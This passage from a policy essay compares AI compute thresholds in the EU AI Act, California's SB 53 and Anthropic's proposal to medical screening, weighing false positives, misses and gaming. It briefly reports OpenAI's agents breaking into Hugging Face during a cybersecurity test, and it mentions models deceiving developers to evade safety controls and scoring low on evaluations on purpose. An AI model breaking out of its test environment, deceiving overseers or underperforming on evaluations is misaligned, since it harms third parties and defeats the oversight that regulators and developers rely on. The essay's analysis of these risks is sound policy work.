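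A miss also costs less than a disaster, because a dangerous model may never cause one and an examination might not have prevented it. Suppose a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the figure at which California's SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic. If an unexamined dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster, and an examination would have prevented it half the time, a miss costs $1 billion × 0.1 × 0.5, or $50 million. If each needless examination costs $1 million, that $50 million is too little to justify the lower cutoff. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, a miss costs $500 million, which easily justifies the lower cutoff.

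Reasonable people disagree about each of these inputs by a factor of ten or more. They can use the rule to identify which input they disagree about, though it won't settle where a real cutoff belongs.

### Why costlier duties need a better filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many false positives because they expect an examination to impose little burden and a miss to do severe harm. When F is small and M is large, the break-even probability is close to zero, so a crude filter is good enough. In disease screening, Wilson and Jungner likewise accept "a fairly high false-positive rate" but want very few false negatives, since a missed case can be a disaster for the patient.

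The argument gets weaker as the law requires more of a developer whose model crosses the cutoff. In the table, the hypothetical cost of a miss stays at $500 million and only the cost of a false positive changes. The descriptions are examples of what that cost might include, not estimates for any actual law.

| Cost of a false positive | What it might include | Break-even probability | Examine the 148 added models (0.7% dangerous)? | Examine the first 67 (27% dangerous)? |
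|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Notification and a short report | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 million | A set of capability evaluations | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 million | Evaluations and tight security | 1% | No | Yes |
| $50 million | Months of delay before release | 9% | No | Yes |
| $200 million | Loss of the model | 29% | No | No |

At $100,000, the regulator can accept a very poor filter. At $200 million, even the higher cutoff is too crude, because about three in four of the models it flags are harmless. Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion without a calculation, writing that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal.

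The burden of a false positive therefore depends on the law. For a small developer in California, it is mostly the effort of publishing a report. In Europe, it includes testing, security and any mitigation the developer must carry out before anyone accepts that the model is harmless. If the law also delays a useful product, the public bears part of the loss. The rule adds these losses together, but they fall on different people. The developer bears most of the burden of needless examinations, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss, so it isn't surprising that developers and safety campaigners want different cutoffs.

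Flagging more models can also make each examination less thorough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold could inundate evaluators with large models that have only benign capabilities. Suppose a regulator has enough staff for 67 thorough examinations and receives 215 models. Each model would get less than a third of the time needed for a thorough examination, and the staff might recognise fewer of the 19 dangerous models than they would have of the original 18. The lower cutoff would then increase both false positives and false negatives.

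### The WHO criteria

Wilson and Jungner also listed ten principles for deciding whether a disease is worth screening for. The list became the standard reference, though people have never agreed on how to apply it. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues) found more than 50 later lists of criteria, most of them overlapping with the original. It notes complaints that the principles are vague, and that a programme can satisfy all of them and still be a bad idea for practical, social or ethical reasons. The principles work better as questions to consider than as a test to pass, and three of them apply directly to compute thresholds.

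#### Can anyone confirm the result?

The principles require facilities for diagnosis, and Wilson and Jungner judge a screening test by how often an "acceptable diagnostic procedure" confirms its results. In the early American programmes they describe, planners worried that many fruitless referrals would damage health agencies' standing with the public and doctors.

A compute threshold meets this criterion only in part. For AI, the confirming test is a set of capability evaluations. Developers and some governments can carry these out, so the facilities exist to some degree, but the results may not be accepted. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine when a model has crossed a safety threshold as an open question. California lets each large developer choose its own tests and thresholds, so two companies could examine equally capable models and reach opposite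 conclusions.

#### Is there an effective response?

Wilson and Jungner considered the ability to treat a condition adequately perhaps the most important criterion for screening. They gave lung cancer as an example of a condition that failed it. Chest X-rays could find the cancer early, but in at least one survey, patients whose cancers were found that way lived little longer, if at all, than those who had gone to a doctor with symptoms. Wilson and Jungner doubted that mass screening for lung cancer alone was useful, and thought it better to teach people about the risks of smoking.

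A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can guard the weights, restrict access, add safeguards or keep the model to itself. If it has already published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so finding the danger helps less, as with finding lung cancer in 1968. Compute has an advantage as a filter here because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins and can arrange testing before release. A law could still flag the right models and do little good if it allowed their release before testing was finished.

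#### Is the total cost acceptable?

Under the principles, the cost of screening includes diagnosing and treating the people a programme finds, as well as the test itself. Wilson and Jungner expected screening to increase the total work of a health service, because it finds so much that needs attention. A survey in Baltimore found at least one major abnormality in 32 percent of the people it screened. In Cortland County, New York, a set of nine tests cost $14.55 a person in 1960, while the average British general practitioner in 1962–63 received about $3 for each patient seen in a year, covering all medical services. Andermann and colleagues note that a genetic test may be inexpensive while the counselling and follow-up cost far more.

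Nearly all the cost of a compute threshold comes from evaluating the models it flags, securing them and checking their developers' work. Calculating training compute is cheap, as defenders of thresholds often stress, but a threshold could still be an expensive policy if it flagged hundreds of harmless models.

Wilson and Jungner's screening principles don't require a disease to be common. They thought phenylketonuria, an extremely uncommon inherited disorder, was worth screening for because its consequences are serious unless doctors treat it very early in life. A defender of compute thresholds can similarly argue that dangerous models are worth screening for, even though their rarity will produce many false positives.

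### Where the medical comparison fails

#### Developers choose their compute

Developers can respond to a compute threshold by using less compute, whereas patients can't immediately lower their blood sugar when a health service announces a cutoff. A company whose planned model would only just cross the threshold gives up little by using slightly less compute.

Developers can lower the filter's sensitivity by trimming training runs to stay just below the cutoff. In the invented example, suppose the developers of 4 of the 18 dangerous models above the higher cutoff did this. The cutoff would then catch 14 of the 20 dangerous models, and its sensitivity would fall from 90 to 70 percent. A regulator that had measured sensitivity on models trained before the law existed would overestimate the filter's current sensitivity.

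A larger share of the models just below the cutoff would also be dangerous. Lowering the cutoff would now catch five dangerous models instead of one, for the same 147 needless examinations. That would be worthwhile if a miss were about 30 times as bad as a false positive. But some developers might then trim their training runs again to stay below the new cutoff.

Heavy duties make each false positive more burdensome and give developers a stronger reason to stay below the cutoff, which increases the number of false negatives. Light duties give developers little reason to do this. Medical screening has a milder version of this problem when an unpleasant test keeps people away, but those people have only avoided the test, whereas an AI developer can change the result by using less compute.

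#### There is no agreed reference test

Doctors can compare mammograms with biopsies and later diagnoses, but AI has no equally accepted test for danger, so nobody can fill in the table's two columns with confidence. The invented example avoids this problem by assuming that 20 models are dangerous. In practice, an evaluation might find nothing because the model is harmless or because the testers didn't know how to bring out what it can do. Whether a model is dangerous can also change after the test if someone fine-tunes it or lets it use more computation.

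Medicine does not always fit this contrast. Blood sugar and blood pressure vary continuously across a population, often with no gap between the healthy and the sick, so Wilson and Jungner call any cutoff on such a scale "arbitrary". They describe a survey in which about 16 percent of adults counted as diabetic under a commonly used blood-sugar limit, although nobody knew whether treating the mild cases did any good. They wanted doctors to base cutoffs on trials showing which patients benefit from treatment, and they opposed alerting people with borderline results until such trials had been done.

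If a disease is defined as a reading above the cutoff, there can be no false positives. Likewise, if "systemic risk" meant only that a model had used more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold would never be wrong, but it would provide no information about danger. The threshold can work as a screening test only if danger is defined separately from compute, so that a later examination can find it or fail to find it.

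Their account of glaucoma, an eye disease, is a better warning for AI regulators than mammography. Doctors screened for glaucoma by measuring the pressure inside the eye, because the test was quick and cheap and the pressure was plausibly connected to the disease. One survey found as many glaucoma patients with normal pressure as with raised pressure, so the test was missing about half of them. Doctors learned this because they could diagnose glaucoma by other means in people whose pressure was normal. AI regulators have no equally dependable way to find out whether compute thresholds miss a similar share of risky models.

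#### Misses go uncounted

A regulator that examines only the models above a cutoff can identify its false positives but learns little about the dangerous models below it. In the invented example, the regulator would know that 18 of the 67 models flagged by the higher cutoff were dangerous, but not whether it had missed 2 dangerous models or 20. Sensitivity would be 90 percent if it had missed 2 and 47 percent if it had missed 20, while specificity would be about 95 percent either way.

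Breast screening programmes solve this by following up the women they don't flag. Onega and colleagues could count 380 missed cancers because the clinics in their study share data with cancer registries, which record later diagnoses, sometimes up to three years late. Another American database, the National Mammography Database, has no such link, so its managers can calculate how many women clinics call back and how many cancers they find, but not sensitivity. According to the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography*, the federal audit rule requires clinics to follow up only the examinations they judged suspicious, though many do more.

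AI regulation resembles a screening database with no disease registry to reveal missed cases. Regulators might eventually discover a dangerous model below the cutoff when it causes harm, but the model can also sit unused for years or cause harm that nobody traces to it. The absence of known disasters involving small models is therefore weak evidence that the cutoff catches all dangerous models.

A regulator could examine a random sample of models below the cutoff, though this would help much less if misses were rare than if they were common. In the invented example, the higher cutoff leaves 933 models unflagged, including the 2 misses. A random sample of 100 would contain neither of them about 80 percent of the time. Even if 25 of the 933 were dangerous, the sample would have about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none. The regulator would learn more by sampling the models it had most reason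 to suspect, such as those just below the cutoff or those that scored unusually well on public tests, but it couldn't treat the results as typical of all models below the cutoff.

#### One miss can affect millions of people

A missed AI model could harm many more people than a missed breast cancer, which can kill one woman. The model could help someone attack a hospital network or make a weapon, and if its weights are public, any number of people can copy it. The closest medical parallel is infectious disease. Wilson and Jungner give the undetected spread of tuberculosis to other people as a further reason to keep false negatives very low.

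The high cost of a miss strengthens the case for accepting many false positives, but it also makes the break-even rule harder to use. If a needless examination costs $1 million and a miss costs $100 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. The regulator would have to distinguish a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, which it should examine, from one with a 1 in a million chance, which it should leave alone. Radiologists can make such fine distinctions because they have hundreds of thousands of past results. No one has comparable records for AI models, and a mistake in the estimate would matter far more than in radiology.

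A low miss rate is also less reassuring when a single miss could do so much harm. A breast screening programme that finds 87 percent of cancers helps most of the women who have one. A compute threshold that caught 19 of 20 dangerous models would have a higher sensitivity, but few people would call it a success if the twentieth caused a disaster that examination would have prevented.

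## What the current cutoffs catch and miss, and where to set them

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had taken more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, and even at that pace the total would pass 60 by the end of 2026. Far fewer models exceed 10^26, and nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many, because most of the compute figures are estimates.

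Most leading developers no longer state a total or publish the model size and token count needed to calculate one.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | about 10^25 | The developer's own statement |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Published size and token count |
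| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published size and token count |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published size and token count |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10^26 | A fifth of Grok 4's total, on Epoch AI's estimates |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | about 10^27 | An estimate on an internet forum |

The figure for Mythos comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. It assumes that Anthropic ran the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips for three months at 40 percent utilisation, using fast 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chips' speed, the same run would total about 6 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are above California's threshold, but they are estimates rather than disclosures by Anthropic.

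GPT-5 is harder to place because Epoch AI estimates its training compute at almost exactly 10^26 operations, so a small error could put it on the wrong side of the threshold. OpenAI would probably count as a frontier developer under SB 53 regardless, because GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^26 operations. But the duty to publish a report with each new model depends on that model's own compute, which only OpenAI knows.

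### Likely false positives

Models that newer ones have overtaken are the easiest false positives to find. Inflection AI said it used about 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, which is the EU's threshold. Four months later Microsoft hired most of the company's staff, and the model attracted little notice after that. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B used nearly twice as much compute, and anyone can now download smaller models that outperform it.

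In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and said it performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which was five months older. The newer model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold, while the older model used nearly four times the threshold. If Meta's claim is right, regulators who fully examined both models would probably classify them the same way, in which case either the 405B model is a false positive or the 70B model is a miss.

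Both models are probably false positives. People have been able to download them for about two years, and no large-scale harm is known to have come from either. That is weak evidence, for the same reasons that all misses are hard to count. But both models are also well behind others that are freely available, so a regulator would learn very little about new dangers by examining them now.

Such models also create less work than their number suggests. A regulator needs to examine a model thoroughly only once, and developers retire old models. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, so a provider can withdraw an obsolete model instead of preparing documents for it.

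New but unremarkable models are a bigger problem. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $7 million. If a dollar buys a third more computation each year, the same run will cost about $3 million by 2027. Companies well behind the leaders will then cross the EU's threshold with models for translation or customer service, and each new model will need a notification and tests.

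### Evidence of misses

The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the best-known case of a strong model below the thresholds. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3's training.

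DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, which allow a rough check. It used about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At about 10^15 operations a second, those chips could have performed at most 10^25 operations, so the total implies utilisation of about a third, which is ordinary for a large run. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, which at $2 a chip-hour adds only about 5 percent to the chip time.

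R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, on mathematics and coding tests. It used about a third of the compute needed to trigger the EU's presumption and about a thirtieth of California's later threshold, so a regulator relying on either number would have had no reason to look at it.

It is less clear whether the filter missed a dangerous model in R1, since capable models are not always dangerous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February 2025 that R1 had done worse than any other model in the company's test of whether models would give out rare information about biological weapons, but that he did not think DeepSeek's models were literally dangerous yet. On that view, the filter should have selected R1 for examination, but the examination would have cleared it.

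The AI Act's test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so R1 may have been a miss under the Act even if it was harmless. The European Commission could still have designated it, but SB 53 gives California no similar power.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these were at the frontier. If he is right, California's threshold misses models from one of the two or three leading developers, as well as efficient models from companies trying to catch up.

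McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't check his claim. The forum estimate of 10^27 for Mythos doesn't contradict it, because he was speaking of most models, not all. His claim also fits Anthropic's 2025 statement to Ethan Mollick, recorded by Willison, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model. But both statements come from Anthropic, which has been campaigning for a lower threshold, and McCandlish's statement supports that position.

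If Anthropic distilled some of these models from larger ones, McCandlish's statement could be accurate even though those models depended on much more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would still fail as a filter, because a regulator that left out the larger models' compute would get the same low number.

The practical loss in California is also smaller than one would expect from the number of missed models. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, it must publish and follow a safety framework. It would not have to publish a report for each model below that threshold, or include those models in the internal risk summaries it sends the state. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a company less interested in doing so could publish nothing about a frontier model below the threshold without breaking this part of the law.

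### California's report and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. McCandlish said a later California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, found that the 10^26 threshold kept incidents like this one outside SB 53. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts and published it on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

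Press accounts suggest that California set out to fix SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident rather than its compute threshold. In September, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the law as setting a high bar for reportable incidents. The governor had just ordered agencies to recommend ways of extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. CalMatters' list of the resulting recommendations includes wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, but no change to the compute threshold. The report may also have criticised the threshold.

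SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" would have excluded the breach under almost any threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and the breach is not known to have caused harm near the scale SB 53 requires for that. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A lawyer might try to fit the breach under that heading, but an attack on another company's computers is not an obvious match.

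Either the threshold or the definition can exclude an incident on its own. With a threshold of 10^25, the breach would most likely still have fallen outside the definition, because nobody died. If the definition had covered every escape from a test environment, the breach would have been reportable only if the agents ran on a model above 10^26, and OpenAI has not published that model's compute total. McCandlish could therefore be right that the threshold excluded the breach, but removing it would probably not have been enough to make the breach reportable.

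The report's other recommendations affect where to set the threshold, because they would make crossing it more burdensome. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Complying with such a law would cost the developer of a harmless model much more than publishing a short report does now. Under the break-even rule, that added cost favors a higher threshold or an exemption for small companies, while the recent incidents favor a lower threshold.

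The report also recommends an emergency shutdown power, which depends much less on the threshold. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control, to use it. They would be acting on what a model had done, and the amount of compute used to train it would add little. None of this is law yet, and the earliest legislators could propose bills is 7 December.

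### Above, at or below the frontier

President Biden's executive order set its general threshold above every model then known. A threshold like this produces no false positives on the day it takes effect, but it misses any existing model that is dangerous. Developers also learn of it before they train the next generation of models. This approach suits a government that thinks current models are safe but is unsure about larger ones.

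Compute sorts the leading models badly, so a threshold placed among them can separate models that perform similarly. A threshold of 2 × 10^26, for example, would have separated GPT-5 from Grok 4, which performed about equally well. McCandlish's account suggests that California's threshold did the same in 2026, with some frontier models above it and some below.

A threshold set well below the compute used to train the leading models can also catch models that match them with less. If the largest models take 10^27 operations to train and equally capable ones can take a tenth as much, the threshold has to be below 10^26 to catch both. The margin also covers developers who trim a training run or underestimate its compute. But the regulator then has to deal with many less capable models, most of them probably harmless.

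A fixed threshold also falls further behind the frontier as training runs grow. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was about half of GPT-4's estimated total, so it was close to the frontier in 2023. By late 2026, the largest estimated run was about a hundred times the threshold. The Commission had not changed the number, but by then it covered dozens of ordinary models instead of a few leading ones.

The main reason to move a threshold down is that better algorithms and post-training keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous ability.

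Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the cutoff, because more and more models will exceed any fixed level, until the regulator can't examine them all properly. Another reason is if the models examined so far have seemed harmless. Suppose officials have examined 50 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and found nothing alarming. If the next model is similar to those 50, the chance that it is dangerous is probably no more than a few percent and may be far lower. That might be too low to justify months of testing, though it could still justify requiring the developer to notify the regulator.

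Harmless results from 2024 show what developers could do with 10^25 operations in 2024. A developer using 2026 methods might get as much from 10^25 operations as an earlier one got from 10^26, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to newer models. A regulator should raise the threshold only on evidence from recently trained models, and it will lose much of that evidence once it stops examining them.

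### Fixed and relative cutoffs

A relative cutoff moves with the largest training run so far, covering, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning compared the two approaches in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, using forecasts of how much compute developers will have and how they will divide it among models.

| Cutoff | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
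| Fixed at 10^26 | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The last row looks more certain than it is because it gives only median forecasts, while the ranges for the fixed cutoffs are 90 percent intervals. Even so, the difference in workload is large. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and from that starting point the forecast implies an average of roughly 20 to 80 new models a year, with more in the later years. A regulator could hire enough staff for 15 examinations a year and expect that to remain about right, but it would find planning for the fixed threshold much harder.

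But a relative cutoff rises as the frontier advances, while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose the cutoff is a tenth of the largest training run, which now uses 10^27 operations and grows fourfold a year. Suppose also that an ability now takes 10^26 operations, the same as the cutoff, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After two years the cutoff is 1.6 × 10^27 operations and the ability takes about 1.1 × 10^25, so a model could have it with less than a hundredth of the compute that would bring it under the law.

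A relative cutoff makes sense only if old dangers matter less than new ones. This is reasonable for some dangers. When a leading model can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can use the model to repair their systems before weaker models can find the same flaws. It is less reasonable for biological weapons, because people remain vulnerable to a disease however long models have been able to help make it.

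Relative cutoffs also make it hard for developers to know whether they are covered. One company's enormous run could release its competitors from their duties overnight, and since companies keep their totals secret, a developer could not tell whether its model was within a factor of ten of the largest. A government could solve this by collecting the totals in confidence and publishing one number each January. Hooker's proposal for a threshold that changes every year would work much the same way.

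A relative cutoff is better for catching new abilities when they first appear, and it keeps the regulator's workload steady. But a regulator that wants to find every model with an ability already known to be dangerous needs a fixed cutoff that it lowers over time, and eventually some measure other than compute.

### Who can change the numbers

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | How |
|---|---|---|
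| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The Secretary of Commerce | By updating the technical conditions for reporting |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | By a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
| SB 53 | The California Legislature | By passing a new law, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology |

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given to it by a law. The Act doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to identify models that match the most advanced ones, growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The threshold was still 10^25 when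 the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

California chose a slower procedure. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but the compute threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it. Even if a bill passed within a year, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about threefold by then, according to one of the more cautious estimates of progress.

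Legislators have a reason to set the threshold themselves, since lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 could bring dozens of companies under the law. But delay can also harm the state. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policy but acting late leaves people exposed. If the threshold excludes some of the leading models, the state also doesn't get the evidence that the law would provide about them.

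### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a law that would impose duties only on developers that meet two conditions. A developer must develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a lower revenue cutoff, giving as an example about $100 million a year, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The June text therefore exempts more small companies than the earlier one would have, even though its compute threshold is low.

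A developer that meets both conditions would have to do much more than California now requires. It would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed the framework, issue a risk report every six months, and engage at least one independent evaluator. It would also need a security programme that could withstand both outside attackers and its own staff. The risk reports would cover every model the developer offers to outside users, including those below 10^25. Using compute and money to identify the company would therefore catch a distilled model that a threshold applied model by model would miss.

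Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and wants limits on that agency's discretion, but it does not say whether the agency could change the compute figure without going back to Congress.

The draft bill that David Sacks attacked in October came from this document. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reproduced in the newsletter post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. None of the four criticisms he answered was about the compute threshold. They concerned state laws, court orders to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic,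 and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents.

The newsletter complains that the draft sets the level of harm too high, since it counts only incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. But Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That requirement would cover a similar breach, and it does more to close the gap in California's law than a lower compute threshold would.

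### Sacks's objection and the cost to small developers

Sacks had been making a related argument since September. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he said that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

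He is right about how fixed costs work. If the duties cost every developer an illustrative $2 million a year, that would be 29 percent of the chip cost of a 10^25 run and about 0.3 percent of the cost of a 10^27 run, at Heim and Koessler's prices. A start-up with 30 employees would also have to move people from building its product to writing risk reports and dealing with evaluators. A law that applied these duties to everyone above 10^25 would give the largest companies an advantage, whether or not they wanted one.

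The size condition in Anthropic's June text is meant to prevent this. The table applies three sets of rules to five invented developers, each of which offers its model in the EU and has no income apart from AI.

| Developer | Largest run | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's June text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
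| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $600 million | Covered | Light duties | Not covered |
| Laboratory with a free model | 5 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Software company | 3 × 10^25 | $800 million | $400 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient developer | 5 × 10^24 | $200 million | $300 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

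For start-ups and independent developers, the June text resolves Sacks's objection almost completely. Neither start-up in the table would have any duties, even though one has used twenty times the threshold. EconoTimes' account of his remarks doesn't mention the size condition. If the draft bill dropped or weakened that condition, his objection would apply again, and Congress could resolve it by writing both the threshold and the size condition into the bill.

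Sacks has a better case about the software company, which is far from the frontier. A 10^25 run costs so little compared with its revenue that the compute condition excludes few companies of its size. Whether they are covered depends mostly on the revenue test, which is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute. In the October post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., Sacks warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That is an exaggeration if he meant start-ups, but AI revenue is growing much faster than inflation, so the number of companies above the $500 million AI revenue threshold will rise unless the agency's yearly review leads to a higher one.

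The burden on such a company would still be modest. A $2 million bill would be 0.25 percent of $800 million in revenue, and a $10 million bill would be 1.25 percent. Smaller firms might also be affected indirectly, for instance if a large company stopped releasing free models because each release required more paperwork. These indirect effects are harder to estimate, and neither side has offered figures.

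Rules that protect small firms also miss some capable models. The well-funded start-up in the table could train a model as capable as GPT-5 and have no duties under Anthropic's text, whereas California would at least require it to publish a report and give notice of serious incidents. The efficient developer resembles DeepSeek in early 2025, and all three sets of rules would miss it unless the European Commission designated its model. A law could reduce the start-up problem by requiring every developer of a model above 10^25, large or small, to send a short notification, and reserving the expensive duties for large companies.

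Sacks and McCandlish also disagree about how much compute frontier models use. Sacks puts the frontier at about 10^27 operations, which makes the proposed threshold of 10^25 look absurdly low. If some of Anthropic's frontier models used less than 10^26, as McCandlish claims, they exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten, which is about the margin Heim and Koessler recommended for improvements after pre-training. A regulator could test both claims without revealing any company's secrets by asking the leading developers for their totals and publishing how many of their current models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, between 10^26 and 10^27, and above 10^27.

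## Other measures that could serve as the first filter

A compute threshold that catches Inflection-2 and misses R1 sorts models poorly, but every other measure also misclassifies some models. Defenders of compute need to show only that it works better than the alternatives at the first step, when a regulator decides which models to examine. Heim and Koessler concede that capability evaluations and effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) track risk better. They prefer plain compute because a first filter has to use something that regulators can measure easily and early.

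The table compares the main candidates. The ratings are judgments, and some of them are close.

| Measure | When a regulator can have it | Cost to obtain | Can outsiders check it? | How easy is it to game? | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Forecast before training | Very low | Yes, with the developer's records | Easy near the cutoff, hard far above it | Loose |
| Capability evaluations | Once a model exists | High | Yes, by repeating the tests | Fairly easy, by testing badly | Closest |
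| Benchmark scores | Once a model exists | Low | Yes, with access to the model | Easy, by scoring low on purpose | Moderate, until scores near the maximum |
| Effective compute | Rough forecast before training | Moderate to high | Barely | Easy, through the choice of adjustment | Closer than plain compute, in principle |
| Number of users | After release | Low for online services | Partly | Fairly easy, through counting rules | Shows how far harm could spread, not what a model can do |
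| Developer's revenue | Before training, from last year's accounts | Very low | Yes, if auditors check the accounts | Hard, if the law counts affiliates | Weak |
| Developer's research spending | Before training, from budgets | Low | Partly | Fairly easy, through accounting choices | Weak to moderate |

Most of the case for training compute is that it describes the model and is available before training begins. The only other measures available that early are effective compute, which involves guesswork, and the company's finances, which don't describe the model. But early notice matters most for security. A regulator that only wants models tested before release can wait until a model exists, and benchmark scores are then a serious alternative.

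The law firm Cravath also lists parameter count as a way to sort models. Developers know this number before training as well, but it doesn't account for the amount of training data. That makes it a more misleading guide than compute, as the comparison of Falcon 180B with Llama-3 8B showed.

### Capability evaluations and benchmark scores

Capability evaluations come closest to measuring danger, but using them as the first filter means running them on every model, which is the expense the filter is supposed to avoid. Governments are also short of people to do the work. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the US government's testing centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a thorough set of evaluations cost $1 million per model, an illustrative figure, testing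 ten models would use the centre's entire annual budget.

A developer can also get a reassuring result without lying by giving the model few attempts at each test. A model that fails a dangerous task on one try may succeed if allowed a hundred. This is a serious problem at the second step too, but there a regulator can concentrate its experts on a few dozen models.

Benchmarks are much cheaper to run because they are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so a computer can mark the results. A filter based on mathematics and coding scores would have flagged R1 but not Falcon 180B. Among past models, benchmark scores have separated strong models from weak ones better than compute has.

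Developers now compete to get the highest scores they can, but nobody has yet attached heavy legal duties to those scores. If a score of 70 percent brought duties with it, a company whose model was near 70 would have a reason to do slightly worse. A model that can answer 72 percent of all possible questions of some kind has about a 1 in 4 chance of scoring below 70 on a test of 200 of them chosen at random. A company that ran five versions of the test with different questions, and reported the lowest score, would get below 70 about three times in four. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the questions and running the test itself, but it would then need access to every model that might be near the line.

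Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most new ones score 95 percent or more. The regulator then has to find a harder test and decide which score on it corresponds to the old cutoff. A compute total means the same thing from one year to the next, even if what a developer can do with it changes.

Some versions of SB 1047 covered both models above a compute threshold and models with similar capabilities. Transformer defends the capabilities clause but admits it is "a bit of a fudge". The clause is vague about which capabilities count and how similar they must be. Unlike SB 53, though, it would have given California a way to regulate a model like R1.

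### Effective compute

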